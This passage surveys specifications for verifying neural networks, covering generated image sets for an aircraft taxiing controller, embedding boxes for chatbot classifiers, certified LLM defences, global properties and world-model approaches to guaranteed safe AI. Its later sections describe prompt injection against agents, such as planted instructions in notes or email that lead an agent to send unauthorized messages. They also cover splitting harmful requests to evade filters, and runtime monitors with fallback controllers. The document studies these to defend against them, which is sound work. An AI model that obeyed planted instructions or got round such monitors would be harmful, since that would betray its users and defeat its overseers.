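- The aircraft stays on the runway, which is 20 metres wide, from any starting position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. The result is inconclusive for some starts near an edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has too little time to turn.
- From any position on the runway and a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

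The motion equations came from physics, the images came from a simulator, and the team chose the runway, the range of positions and the number of latent variables. They also narrowed the range of each latent variable from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8] because the generator often made flawed images near the limits. This removed 36% of the latent square but hardly changed their measure of image coverage. The change was reasonable, but it meant that they adjusted the specification after early verification results had revealed the flaws.

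The proofs also leave out changes that a norm ball would include. An earlier study, apparently of the same controller, found sequences of small noise disturbances that steered the aircraft off the runway. The proofs are consistent with this finding because the generator does not produce those noisy images.

In another VNN-COMP benchmark, cGAN, one network generates images of a road with a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and a second network estimates that distance from the image. The verifier checks that the two distances roughly agree. In 2026, the best verifiers proved eight of the 21 instances and found counterexamples for 12. Because the two networks were trained together, a proof shows only that they agree with each other, and the estimate could still be wrong for a photograph of a real road.

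### Are real images among the generated ones?

All these guarantees hold for images the model can produce. To apply them to a deployed system, an engineer also has to know that the camera's images are among these, or close enough to them, which the proof does not establish.

Katz and colleagues measured the gap by finding, for each training image, the closest image the generator could make for the same position and heading. They used a verifier for the search and measured closeness as the Euclidean distance between pixel values. Recall is the share of training images within a chosen distance of a generated one. They used it to find a serious fault in a second small generator, which had learned to draw only the gaps between centre-line dashes. For the generator used in the proofs, the worst match had a slight error in the angle of the runway's edge line.

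Recall here depends on a pixel norm, with the weaknesses described earlier. For example, a distance of 1 could mean that all 128 pixels change by about 23 brightness levels out of 255. The measurements also used the training images, not new ones. Those images came from a simulator, so the measurements don't show how closely the simulator matches a real runway in rain or at dusk. The team left other weather and times of day to future work.

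Wong and Kolter calculate a similar measure on test images, the distance from a changed image to the closest image in the learned set. The average was 0.005 for CIFAR-10 corruptions and 0.006 for lighting. If these are mean squared errors per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, 0.005 corresponds to a typical difference of about 18 brightness levels. That is more than twice the standard L∞ radius of 8 levels for CIFAR-10, so a network could respond differently to the real image and its closest match.

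They also proved that good enough training makes this error small for most of the ball's probability, but acknowledged that real autoencoders may not reach the theoretical limit. The theorem concerns changes like those in the training pairs, so a small error doesn't show that the autoencoder models snow well if the pairs contain no snow.

A norm ball could help close the gap. Suppose every real image lies within a distance r of a generated image for the same position and heading. A verifier could then check the controller on every image within r of a generated one, and the proof would cover the real images too. The radius would come from the generator's measured error. Katz and colleagues leave combining generated changes with noise to future work.

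Sampling can support a value of r but cannot prove it. If 10,000 new and independent images all lay within r, an engineer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of images from the same source lie further away. A camera taking one image per second could still produce about one such image an hour. The estimate also no longer applies if the weather or the camera changes.

Visual similarity is also a poor guide to whether robustness will carry over to new conditions. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained robust networks on several kinds of images and tested them on a kind left out of training. Both certified robustness and robustness to attacks carried over to some extent, but how much did not correlate well with FID, a common measure of how similar two collections of images look. So a generator with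 a good FID score may still be a poor basis for a guarantee.

Older evidence from real photographs also suggests caution. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that methods that worked against synthetic changes gave little or no consistent improvement on naturally occurring ones. Only training on larger datasets helped broadly, and even then the gains were small and inconsistent.

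Wu and colleagues suggest that people inspect both the generated changes and the counterexamples. If a counterexample looks realistic, the classifier needs improving, and if it looks unrealistic, the generator does. Inspection can expose unrealistic images in the set, but a person who looks only at generated images may not notice that a common kind of real image is missing.

### Has recent work narrowed the gap?

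The competition results show progress on the proofs. In 2026, nine verifiers settled all 60 instances of LinearizeNN, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. This benchmark is built from the taxiing controller and its generator, and tests whether the joined network stays close to a simpler linear approximation. Ladner and colleagues in 2026 describe MetaRoom, the shear benchmark, cGAN and LinearizeNN almost exactly as Kaulen and colleagues did in 2025. None of these descriptions includes a measurement of how closely the images match those from a real camera, so the higher scores are not evidence that the gap between them has narrowed.

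Three newer techniques could help, though none of the benchmarks described in the 2026 report tests them for this purpose.

Diffusion models can make more realistic images than the small generators above. But a standard diffusion model starts from noise with as many numbers as the image, which brings back the large number of inputs that the generator was meant to avoid. It also runs a large network many times, and the errors in a verifier's bounds can grow with each run. An engineer could train a smaller network to imitate the diffusion model, as Katz and colleagues did with their generator, but would have to measure what the smaller network had lost. Network size alone may not be the obstacle, since the networks in the cGAN benchmark have up to 68 million parameters and the best verifiers settled 20 of its 21 instances.

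An engineer could use a vision-language model, which scores how well an image matches a sentence, to state the property itself. The engineer could define a pedestrian image as one that matches "a street with a pedestrian" better than "an empty street", and require the network to detect a pedestrian in every such image. This definition is an inequality between two scores, so a verifier could in principle use it. However, the vision-language model is also a neural network with errors and adversarial examples, so some images that meet the definition will look like noise, and some images of real pedestrians will not meet it. A proof would show that the detector finds a pedestrian in every image that meets the definition, but someone would still have to test whether the vision-language model recognizes pedestrians correctly.

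For each camera image that arrives, a run-time monitor could search for a generated image within r of it and hand control to a pilot or a simpler system if it finds none. As with the activation patterns described earlier, the system would treat inputs outside the verified set as unproven. The search should be manageable for the taxiing generator, which has four inputs and produces 128 pixels.

But the monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, which the network is meant to estimate. Suppose a worn centre line makes the view from 4 metres off centre look like a generated view from 1 metre off centre. The monitor would accept the image, although the proof covers that image only for an aircraft 1 metre off centre. To detect the mistake, the system would need another source of position, such as satellite navigation.

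## What takes the place of the ball when the input is language?

An image can change gradually, but there is no natural measure of a small change to a sentence. Adding "not" to "You should take these tablets with alcohol" changes one word and reverses the advice. "Are you a robot?" and "Is somebody human typing this?" share no words, yet a chatbot should treat them as the same question. A limit on the number of changed words would allow the added "not" and exclude the paraphrase.

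Whether an edit changes the correct label also depends on the task. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, altered sentences automatically to test two classifiers. For a classifier that detects questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, they allowed edits that add negations, because "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" is still such a question. They excluded these edits for a classifier that detects medical questions, because "no pain when straightening knee" may no longer be one.

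One replacement for the ball is a list of allowed word substitutions. Each word gets a set of substitutes, and the classifier must give the same answer for every combination. A 20-word sentence with five substitutes per word has 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, too many to test individually. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, so a verifier can instead enclose the vectors of each word and its substitutes in a box, then use interval arithmetic to bound the network's output over all the boxes. Jia and colleagues trained and certified text classifiers this way in 2019. The proof covers every combination of the listed words, but not a paraphrase with a different structure.

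### A box around a sentence

Casadio and colleagues work with whole sentences. An encoder, a language model trained to give similar sentences similar vectors, turns each sentence into a point. A small classifier then labels the point, and the verifier checks the classifier over a region around that point. The competition benchmark safeNLP comes from this work.

The two datasets concern questions that a chatbot should handle with care. The first has 6,800 sentences. In half of them, the user asks, or may be asking, whether they are talking to a robot. Some laws require a chatbot to answer that question truthfully. The second has 1,417 medical questions and 1,500 other questions, all from Reddit. A company might want to answer the medical ones with a scripted reply instead of letting a language model give advice.

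To build a region, the method rewrites a sentence in several ways. Simple rules add typos, repeat or delete words, or reorder them, and a language model produces full rephrasings. The encoder turns the original and its rewrites into points, and the region is the box that runs from their lowest to their highest value in each dimension. In two dimensions, if the original is at (0.20, 0.50) and two rewrites are at (0.30, 0.40) and (0.25, 0.60), the box covers 0.20 to 0.30 in the first dimension and 0.40 to 0.60 in the second. The real boxes have 30 dimensions. Before building the box, the method rotates the axes to follow the directions in which the sentences vary most, because an upright box around a diagonal row of points would be mostly empty.

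The classifier has 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and two outputs, for a total of 4,226 weights and constants. This is in line with the 4,000 parameters that Kaulen and colleagues list for safeNLP. The classifier labelled 93.57% of test sentences correctly on the robot questions and 94.49% on the medical ones.

Casadio and colleagues used ERAN, a verifier that computes bounds without splitting, to compare these boxes with ordinary L∞ balls around each sentence's point. They also generated a large set of rewritten questions and counted how many fell inside any of the regions.

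| Dataset and region | Regions verified | Rewrites inside a region |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, ball of radius 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Robot, ball of radius 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| Robot, box around word-level rewrites | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Medical, ball of radius 0.005 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical, ball of radius 0.05 | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Medical, box around rephrasings | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The last column includes regions that the verifier could not prove, so a high figure there does not guarantee that number of sentences. The smallest balls are easy to verify, but only ten of 11,209 rewritten medical questions fell inside one. A ball of radius 0.05 is ten times as wide as these in each of 30 dimensions, so its volume is 10³⁰ times as large, and proofs rarely succeed.

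On the medical questions, ERAN verified ten times as many of the boxes as of the larger balls, although the boxes have about 200 times the volume on average. Some of that advantage came from ERAN's loose bounds. Marabou, a complete verifier, verified 61.57% of the boxes and 37.96% of the balls. Training the classifier against the worst points in the boxes raised Marabou's result for the boxes to 82.24%, and α,β-CROWN verified 88.41% of them for the same network.

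### The embedding gap

The encoder maps each sentence to a point in the embedding space, but most points in that space don't correspond to any sentence. Nobody can invert the encoder to list the sentences in a box, so a proof about the box may cover no sentence that anyone would write, or may cover sentences that differ in meaning from those the box was built around. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap.

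They measure the first problem by the share of rewrites that fall inside the regions, as in the table. This share probably overstates how many new users' questions the regions would cover, because the rewrites are altered training questions. In a later experiment with more kinds of rewriting, the best network's verified boxes contained 70.6% of the medical rewrites and 21.65% of the robot ones. Those rewrites appear to be largely the ones used to define the boxes. If so, most lie in a box by construction, which would explain why the figures are close to the shares of boxes verified, 73.47% and 21.89%.

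Whether boxes include sentences with another meaning is measured by counting those that contain a sentence from the opposite class. In the worst case, three of 3,400 robot boxes (0.09%) and none of the 989 medical boxes did. One of the sentences was "You a chump", a rewrite of "Are you a chump?", which is worded like "Are you a robot?" but doesn't ask about identity.

The 0.09% figure counts only sentences derived from the opposite class, so it leaves out rewrites that lost their original meaning. The language model Vicuna, for example, turned a message asking whether the chatbot was human into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" Two people checked a sample of 290 rewrites. One judged that 20% of Vicuna's rephrasings of robot questions no longer deserved the original label, and the other judged that 24% didn't, though they often disagreed about which ones. A box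 built around such a rephrasing requires the wrong answer there, just as a large ball around a handwritten 3 can require the wrong answer for a 5. Filtering out rewrites that the encoder places far from the original may help, but it relies on the encoder's measure of similarity.

How much these errors matter depends on what the classifier is for. Casadio and colleagues propose it as a filter in front of a large language model and verify only the class that the filter should catch. If a box for medical questions also contains a harmless question, the user gets an unnecessary scripted reply. A box certified as safe would be more dangerous, because a harmful question inside it would reach the language model.

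The proof also starts from the encoder's output, so it does not cover the encoder itself. The smallest encoder in the study has 22 million parameters, compared with about 4,000 in the classifier. Enlarging the box could cover small errors in the encoder's arithmetic, but a paraphrase that the encoder maps outside the box gets no guarantee.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes the same gap for any program that contains a neural network. The program converts an object that people understand into numbers with a function e, runs the network f, and converts the result back with a function u. A proof about the whole program then has three parts:

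1. The network f has some property on vectors.
2. Any network with that property makes the combination of e, f and u behave correctly on real objects.
3. If the combination behaves correctly, so does the program around it.

A neural network verifier proves only the first part. For an aircraft sensor, the second part is easy because e might just divide a distance by its maximum. For sentences, the second part would require a proof that e maps every way of asking whether a chatbot is human into a verified box, and nobody has a mathematical description of all those questions.

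The gap appears even with simple data, such as an input that is either "no" or "yes", encoded as 0 or 1. To save time, engineers often let the verifier consider every number from 0 to 1. A proof over that range covers both real answers, but a counterexample at 0.97 corresponds to neither. Cordeiro and colleagues recommend specification languages in which the engineer has to state the conversion functions e and u explicitly. They acknowledge that the engineer still has to connect vectors to meanings when defining those functions.

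### When the model writes text

A large language model produces free text, so there is no fixed list of labels to keep constant. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that security problems for these models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the norm-ball problem, which is still largely unsolved. Two of the four, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, did much of the work on norm-ball attacks described earlier.

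One explanation for the missing ball is that a rule for a language model can apply to every input, whereas an image classifier's correct answer depends on the image. Replacing a cat with a dog is not an attack, because it changes the correct answer, so researchers needed a limit that would keep the image recognisable as a cat. A rule that a model must never explain how to build a bomb applies whatever the user types. The attacker doesn't have to stay close to any original prompt, so there is no natural centre for a ball.

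The forbidden output is also hard to define. "Harmful" has no formal meaning, and people without specialist knowledge struggle to judge whether a set of instructions would work. Some successful attacks are trivial, such as asking a model to repeat a harmful passage the user supplied.

Searching for attacks is harder on text than on images because text changes in discrete steps. On images, an attacker can follow the gradient of the loss to a bad input, and automated attacks reliably outperform people. On text, automated search is often little better than random, and people find many of the strongest attacks through role-play, persuasion or long conversations. A failed automated attack is therefore weak evidence that a language model is safe.

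Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. The judge can make mistakes, and a defence that filters outputs in a similar way can score almost perfectly because the judge misses the same harmful answers as the filter. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

Rando and colleagues consider, among other objections, that preventing a forbidden output should be easier than classifying every image correctly, since the rule never changes. They reply that a user can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. They accept the objection that newer models may be harder to attack with typical methods, but see little improvement against the worst attacks. They also report the view that the field is finally studying real attackers instead of an artificial game, which fits the earlier criticism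 of the norm ball.

They advise separating the aim of showing that a deployed model can cause harm from the aim of making scientific progress. Such a demonstration is useful even without an exact definition of harm, but scientific progress needs narrow problems that researchers can state formally. One such problem would limit the attacker to a prefix of fixed length.

### Guarantees for a few tokens

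Certified defences for language models solve problems of this narrow kind, usually with a limit on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) an attacker may add or change.

The simplest example is erase-and-check, from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023). It uses a filter that labels prompts harmful or safe. To protect against up to 20 tokens added at the end, it runs the filter on the full prompt and on the 20 shorter versions made by removing the last token, the last two, and so on. If the filter flags any of these 21 versions, the system rejects the prompt. So if the filter flags a harmful request on its own, the system will also reject that request with up to 20 tokens added at the end, because one of the versions it checks is the original request.

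The proof needs no analysis of the network, but the filter may have to check many versions of each prompt. If the attacker may insert three tokens anywhere in a prompt that ends up 100 tokens long, the filter has to check 166,751 versions. More checks also mean more chances to reject a harmless prompt by mistake. If the filter wrongly flagged each of 21 versions with an independent probability of 1%, it would reject 19% of harmless prompts. In practice, the versions resemble one another, so the true figure would probably be lower.

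A more recent approach adapts randomized smoothing to text. *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates guarantees for defences that randomly alter a prompt before processing it. For one of these defences, the guarantee covers, on average, changes to 2.02 tokens or an added suffix of 6.41 tokens.

These results qualify the claim by Rando and colleagues that existing defences offer no quantifiable security. The guarantees hold for attacks of limited length, but that length is measured from a harmful request that the filter already recognizes. A prompt written from the start as fiction may contain no such request, in which case deleting tokens would not recover one.

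Prompt injection fits the limit even less well. An attacker puts instructions into material, such as a web page or an email, that a language model will read while working for someone else. The attacker writes the whole text and can make it hundreds of words long, so a guarantee for six added tokens covers almost none of these attacks. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, the text is much closer to an unconstrained input than to a small perturbation.

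### Limits on what an agent may do

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as sending an email or moving a file. A requirement for an agent can cover its actions instead of its text. Rando and colleagues note that a prompt injection often has a clear goal, such as making an agent send an unauthorized email, and that a test environment can directly record whether the agent did so.

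A useful requirement might be that the agent never sends a file to anyone who lacks permission to read it, whatever text it encounters. This requirement has no ε. It covers every possible email and web page because it restricts what the agent can do after reading them. The agent can still give different answers to different texts, which it must do to be useful.

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, enforces requirements of this sort with ordinary software around the language model. Carlini and Tramèr also worked on it. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the person named in yesterday's meeting notes. The system works as follows:

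1. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: open the notes, find the name and address, fetch the report, send it.
2. A separate language model reads the notes and extracts the address. It has no access to email or any other tool.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks a written policy. If the recipient has no right to read the report, it blocks the email or asks the user.

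An attacker who can edit the notes might insert a false address or a page of instructions. The instructions cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote it never saw the notes. The false address can reach the email step, but it carries a record of its source, and the policy applies to it. If the interpreter is correct, this argument holds however persuasive the inserted text is, even if neither model resists it. The interpreter is conventional code that engineers can inspect and test.

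This protection made the agent somewhat less capable. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the system completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Some tasks are difficult because the right plan depends on the contents of a document that the planning model is not allowed to read.

The guarantee also covers only what the policy mentions. If an attacker changes the time of a meeting in the notes, the agent may put the wrong time in the user's calendar, which is a permitted action with a false value. A user who has to approve many emails may start approving them without looking. Because the design treats the user's request as trusted, it doesn't stop a user who asks for something harmful.

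## Must a useful specification contain knowledge of the deployment environment?

The specifications that came closest to a real requirement contained facts that a norm ball leaves out, such as how fast an aircraft can turn or who may read a file. This suggests that every useful specification needs such facts. In steps, the argument is:

1. Which inputs a network will receive, and which answers are acceptable, are facts about the task and its surroundings.
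2. A norm ball takes in only a few of these facts: some example inputs, their labels and ε.
3. So a proof of norm-ball robustness leaves open whether the network meets its requirement.
4. So a useful specification has to include more facts about the task and its surroundings.

The first premise is true of most networks, since a list of pixel values doesn't define a pedestrian. The second is roughly right, although a ball whose ε comes from a sensor's data sheet also includes a fact about the sensor.

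The third step follows because the deployment environment can change while the certificates stay the same. For example, one of the traffic-sign networks described earlier would meet a 90% accuracy requirement in Germany and fail it in China, with the same certificates in both countries.

The fourth step needs more support. A specification can be useful without being sufficient, as with the minimum test for image classifiers, so "useful" has to mean that proving the specification nearly establishes that the network meets its requirement. Even then, the failure of one specification doesn't rule out all others that contain little knowledge of the environment, because some property might be strong enough to guarantee acceptable behaviour everywhere. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) puts this possibility at the top of its scale of environment models, where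 there is no model at all and the property holds in every possible world.

### Properties that cover every input

The obvious candidates for a useful specification that needs no knowledge of the deployment environment are global properties, which apply to a network's whole input domain. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) shows how to state several of them for existing verifiers as hyperproperties, which compare a network's outputs on two or more inputs. In the table, x and x′ are any two inputs in the domain.

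| Property | What it requires | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If x′ differs from x only by a larger value of one input, a given output does not rise | The input, the output and the direction |
| Lipschitz bound | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ K‖x′ − x‖ | K and the scale of each input |
| Global robustness | If ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ τ | ε and τ |
| Dependency fairness | If x and x′ differ only in a sensitive attribute, they get the same class | The attribute |

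To check such a property, Boetius and Leue join copies of the network to two small, hand-built networks. One produces the inputs to compare, and the other turns the results into a number that is negative only if the property fails. For the Lipschitz bound, that number is K‖x′ − x‖ − ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖. An ordinary verifier then has to prove that the number is never negative.

The last column of the table shows where knowledge of the task comes in. Monotonicity suits the maintenance network that estimates the remaining life of bearings, but it would be wrong for one that estimates a patient's risk from body temperature, because both fever and hypothermia are dangerous. The constant K has to be large enough for the network's output to change as fast as the correct answer does. If a power station has to match every extra megawatt of demand, K = 0.5 is too small, because the network's output could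 rise by only half a megawatt for each one.

Specifying fairness requires more knowledge of the deployment environment. Boetius and Leue call dependency fairness overly simplistic, because a developer can satisfy it by withholding the sensitive attribute from the network. A lender's network that never receives an applicant's ethnicity would pass, even if it refused everyone in a postcode where most residents belong to one ethnic group. Someone would need to know the postcode's ethnic makeup to notice the problem.

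Specifying some global properties therefore requires only one or two facts about the task, and those facts may hold wherever the network runs. For example, bearings wear out in any airline's fleet. But these properties are weak, because a network with a constant output satisfies all four, as well as local robustness.

Even one fact is easy to write down incorrectly. Boetius and Leue describe monotonicity as a rule that an output may not increase when a given input increases, presumably with the other inputs held fixed. But their formula, as printed, lets the other inputs change. If two bearings have equal wear but different temperatures, each has at least as much wear as the other, so neither estimate may be higher. The two estimates must therefore be equal, which means the network cannot use any input except wear.

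### Sorting needs almost no knowledge of the environment

Sorting is a better counterexample to the argument. A program sorts a list of numbers correctly if its output contains the same numbers, each as many times as in the input, and no number is larger than the next. This specification covers every possible list, so we can write it without knowing which lists occur in practice.

Slightly odder tasks work the same way. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) specify a program that sorts only the entries at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, so that 9, 4, 5, 2, 8, 1 becomes 2, 4, 5, 9, 8, 1. Their specification has three conditions: the output rearranges the input, the other entries stay where they are, and the entries at the chosen positions are in order. A program is correct exactly when it meets all three.

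Even sorting depends a little on context. Someone has to choose ascending or descending order, and alphabetical order varies by language. Swedish puts "ä" after "z", while German usually sorts it with "a". But the first premise is mostly false for sorting, because the input and the meaning of "sorted" determine the acceptable answer.

Few neural networks have tasks whose correct outputs can be defined in writing, since people mostly use machine learning where they can't write such a definition. For image classification, Tramèr and colleagues prove in Lemma 4 that a perfect distance formula is as hard to find as a perfect classifier. ACAS Xu is an intermediate case. Someone could specify that the network must match the original table without knowing anything about flight, but only because the table's designers had already supplied that knowledge.

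Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a model of the world, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs. Many requirements concern outcomes, such as whether two aircraft collide, which depend on what happens after the output. The argument therefore applies to requirements about outcomes, and to categories such as "pedestrian" that people define by pointing to things in the world, but not to sorting.

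### Can an AI write the specification?

Another objection is that engineers don't have to supply the knowledge, because it can come from data or from an AI that writes the specification. The specification would still need the knowledge, but engineers would no longer have to provide it. The activation patterns and image generators described earlier already draw some of it from data. A language model could add more, because its training text covers aviation, medicine and many other fields. It might suggest an exception that an engineer forgot, such as the intruder far above in ACAS Xu.

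Most research so far tests the narrower skill of turning a complete written problem into a formal specification. The specification is faithful if it accepts every correct output and rejects every incorrect one. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that must find the first position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first 20 is at position 1, counting from 0. A specification that requires only a position containing 20 would wrongly accept position 3 as well.

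Agarwal and colleagues asked models to write specifications for 581 programming-contest problems. They ran the specifications on the official tests and on cases that contestants had devised to break one another's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a faithful specification for 77.8% of the problems, and the other frontier models did so for 51.1% to 57.8%. The faulty specifications left out conditions on the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones. The models often wrote faulty specifications for problems they could solve with correct code.

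Scores vary widely with the kind of specification:

- Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *TLA+-Bench*, tested specifications of how a whole system changes from step to step. The strongest model was correct 16% of the time, or 26% when it received the names used in the interface.
- *CodeSpecBench* (2026) reports a best score of 47.0% on single functions, where specifications tended to be too loose. On whole code repositories, they were more often too strict.
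- Yang and colleagues report a best score of 28% for models from late 2025. This probably understates the models' ability to write specifications, because a model also had to prove that each specification accepted the test cases. Even for specifications written by experts, the best model managed this only 30% of the time.

*AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan et al., 2026) has since raised the scores by training models with rewards for specifications that gave the right verdicts on test cases. The share of 300 programming problems that its larger model, with 27 billion parameters, solved within four attempts rose from 14.3% to 84.3%, higher than for any frontier model tested. On a separate benchmark, Verina, the share solved within four attempts rose from 21.9% to 90.5%, and the trained model solved 84.5% on a single attempt.

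The remaining errors can be hard to find. AI models also wrote the reference specifications for the 300 problems, and all had passed the tests and the checks by AI judges. Human reviewers still found errors in 21 problems, and attempts to prove the reference programs correct revealed errors in one more, an error rate of about 7%. Agarwal and colleagues likewise found that an AI judge missed 26% of the failures their tests caught.

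All these studies start from a full problem statement or description, and most also have tests that determine the right answer. For an aircraft or a clinic, somebody first has to work out what the statement should contain. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, points out that only the user can settle whether a specification is correct. Even "remove duplicates" is ambiguous, since applying it to 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could give either 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4.

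Software can help draw out what the user wants. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, writes several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84%. This works when the user knows the right output, but a user who doesn't know how much a sensor drifts in cold weather has to measure it.

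### What a stronger prover can settle

AI systems can now write long proofs in languages such as Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. Work by Wang and colleagues in November 2026 shows the scale of proof now possible for ordinary programs. Each of their 3,037 problems stated the condition on the output in two ways, as a logical statement and as code that can be run on tests. For every problem, they proved that the two versions agree on all valid inputs. For the 300 test problems, they also proved that a reference program meets the specification, typically in about 160 lines.

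Attempting these proofs helped find faulty specifications. In 31 of the 3,037 problems, the two versions did not agree until the team repaired them, although tests and AI judges had accepted both. But a proof that two versions agree can't reveal a mistake they share. The reviewers of the 300 test problems found nine such mistakes.

A prover takes the stated property as given. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. A better prover would prove this faster, but the program would still be useless. Experts can miss such gaps too. Lahiri describes a specification GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements that two lists share. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", even though an empty list always satisfied it.

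Amster and colleagues collected 182 cases in which a program's formal contract did not match its written requirement. In every case, the verifier proved that the program met its contract. To detect such mismatches, they had one AI model describe the contract in plain English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compare that description with the requirement. The method flagged 94.5% of the mismatched contracts and accepted 91.7% of the matching ones.

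Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI-written contracts are wrong. At those rates, the method would accept about 831 contracts, and five or six of them (0.7%) would be wrong. The contracts in the study came from short textbook programs, so the rates may be worse for larger systems. The method also compares a contract only with the written requirement. If the requirement leaves out ice on the runway, a contract that leaves it out too can still match.

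Stronger provers do help indirectly. Engineers verified simple boxes partly because richer properties took too much computation. As provers become more efficient, engineers can include more sensors, longer periods and more possible responses from pilots, though they still have to describe all of these correctly.

### The dispute over world models

Dalrymple and colleagues propose putting far more of the environment into the proof. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts. A world model (E in the earlier notation) mathematically describes the consequences of an AI system's output. A safety specification (φ) states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then provides a proof that the outcome will be acceptable, or a limit on the probability that it won't be. The co-authors include Christian Szegedy, whose group discovered adversarial examples, and Clark Barrett, who helped create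 Reluplex.

They argue that tests alone are not enough, because the world can change after the test. A self-driving car may cover a million miles safely, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Anyone who builds a world model has to state their assumptions about those drivers, so other people can examine them.

The model may also be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues want the guarantee to account for that. If the model has at most a probability p of error at each step, a system proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.0001 and one step per second, this lower bound falls to about 70% after an hour. Even a very accurate model therefore gives a weak guarantee over a long period unless something corrects its errors.

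Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can build adequate models for the threats that matter most, because proofs apply to systems of symbols that match physical systems only approximately. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

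Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and simulating it would also require detailed measurements of its starting state.

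Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, raises a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be coarse if it errs on the safe side. It doesn't have to predict a machine's exact temperature if it can guarantee that the temperature stays below 50 degrees. Similarly, Ammann suggests blocking any virus with a protein that could help it enter a human cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies, but it avoids the need to simulate a whole body.

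The reply answers Dickson's demand for precision, but a cautious model has its own problems. If the model of a road allows every other driver to do anything, a crash is always possible and no proof can succeed. Engineers have to rule out some behaviour, and each exclusion is a claim about real drivers that could be false. The virus check also guards against only one kind of harm. Dickson mentions DNA inserted directly into a cell, which would not need a viral protein to get in.

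Ammann's other safeguard is a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a simpler, trusted controller when they diverge. In one version, the verifier has to prove only that the trusted controller could still take over safely. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. If the system checks once a second, the car travels 20 metres between checks, so the AI may keep driving at that speed as long as the road is clear for at least 45 metres. This rule needs no model of how the AI chooses its route.

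The monitor does need a reliable measurement of those 45 metres. If that measurement comes from a camera and a neural network, specifying what the camera sees is again difficult. The monitor also needs enough warning to act, which it would not have in the ACAS Xu encounter where the aircraft meet in less than a second.

The two sides disagree less about where such proofs are possible. Ammann thinks the approach suits power grids and supply chains, where people understand the science well, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Neither side defends a specification that ignores the environment. If Dickson is right about viruses, no adequate specification is available for them, and a norm ball would not be adequate either.

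### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. The programme, initially led by Dalrymple, started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in business and safety-critical settings, including physical systems.

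ARIA has since changed the plan twice. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains why ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. General-purpose models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to gain most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for modelling and proof.

ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications and moved its main demonstrations to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

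ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, and doesn't say that world models proved too hard to build. But most of the new projects will now not test the disputed claim about physical environments. A program's environment is easier to describe than a road or a human body, because people designed much of what the program interacts with.

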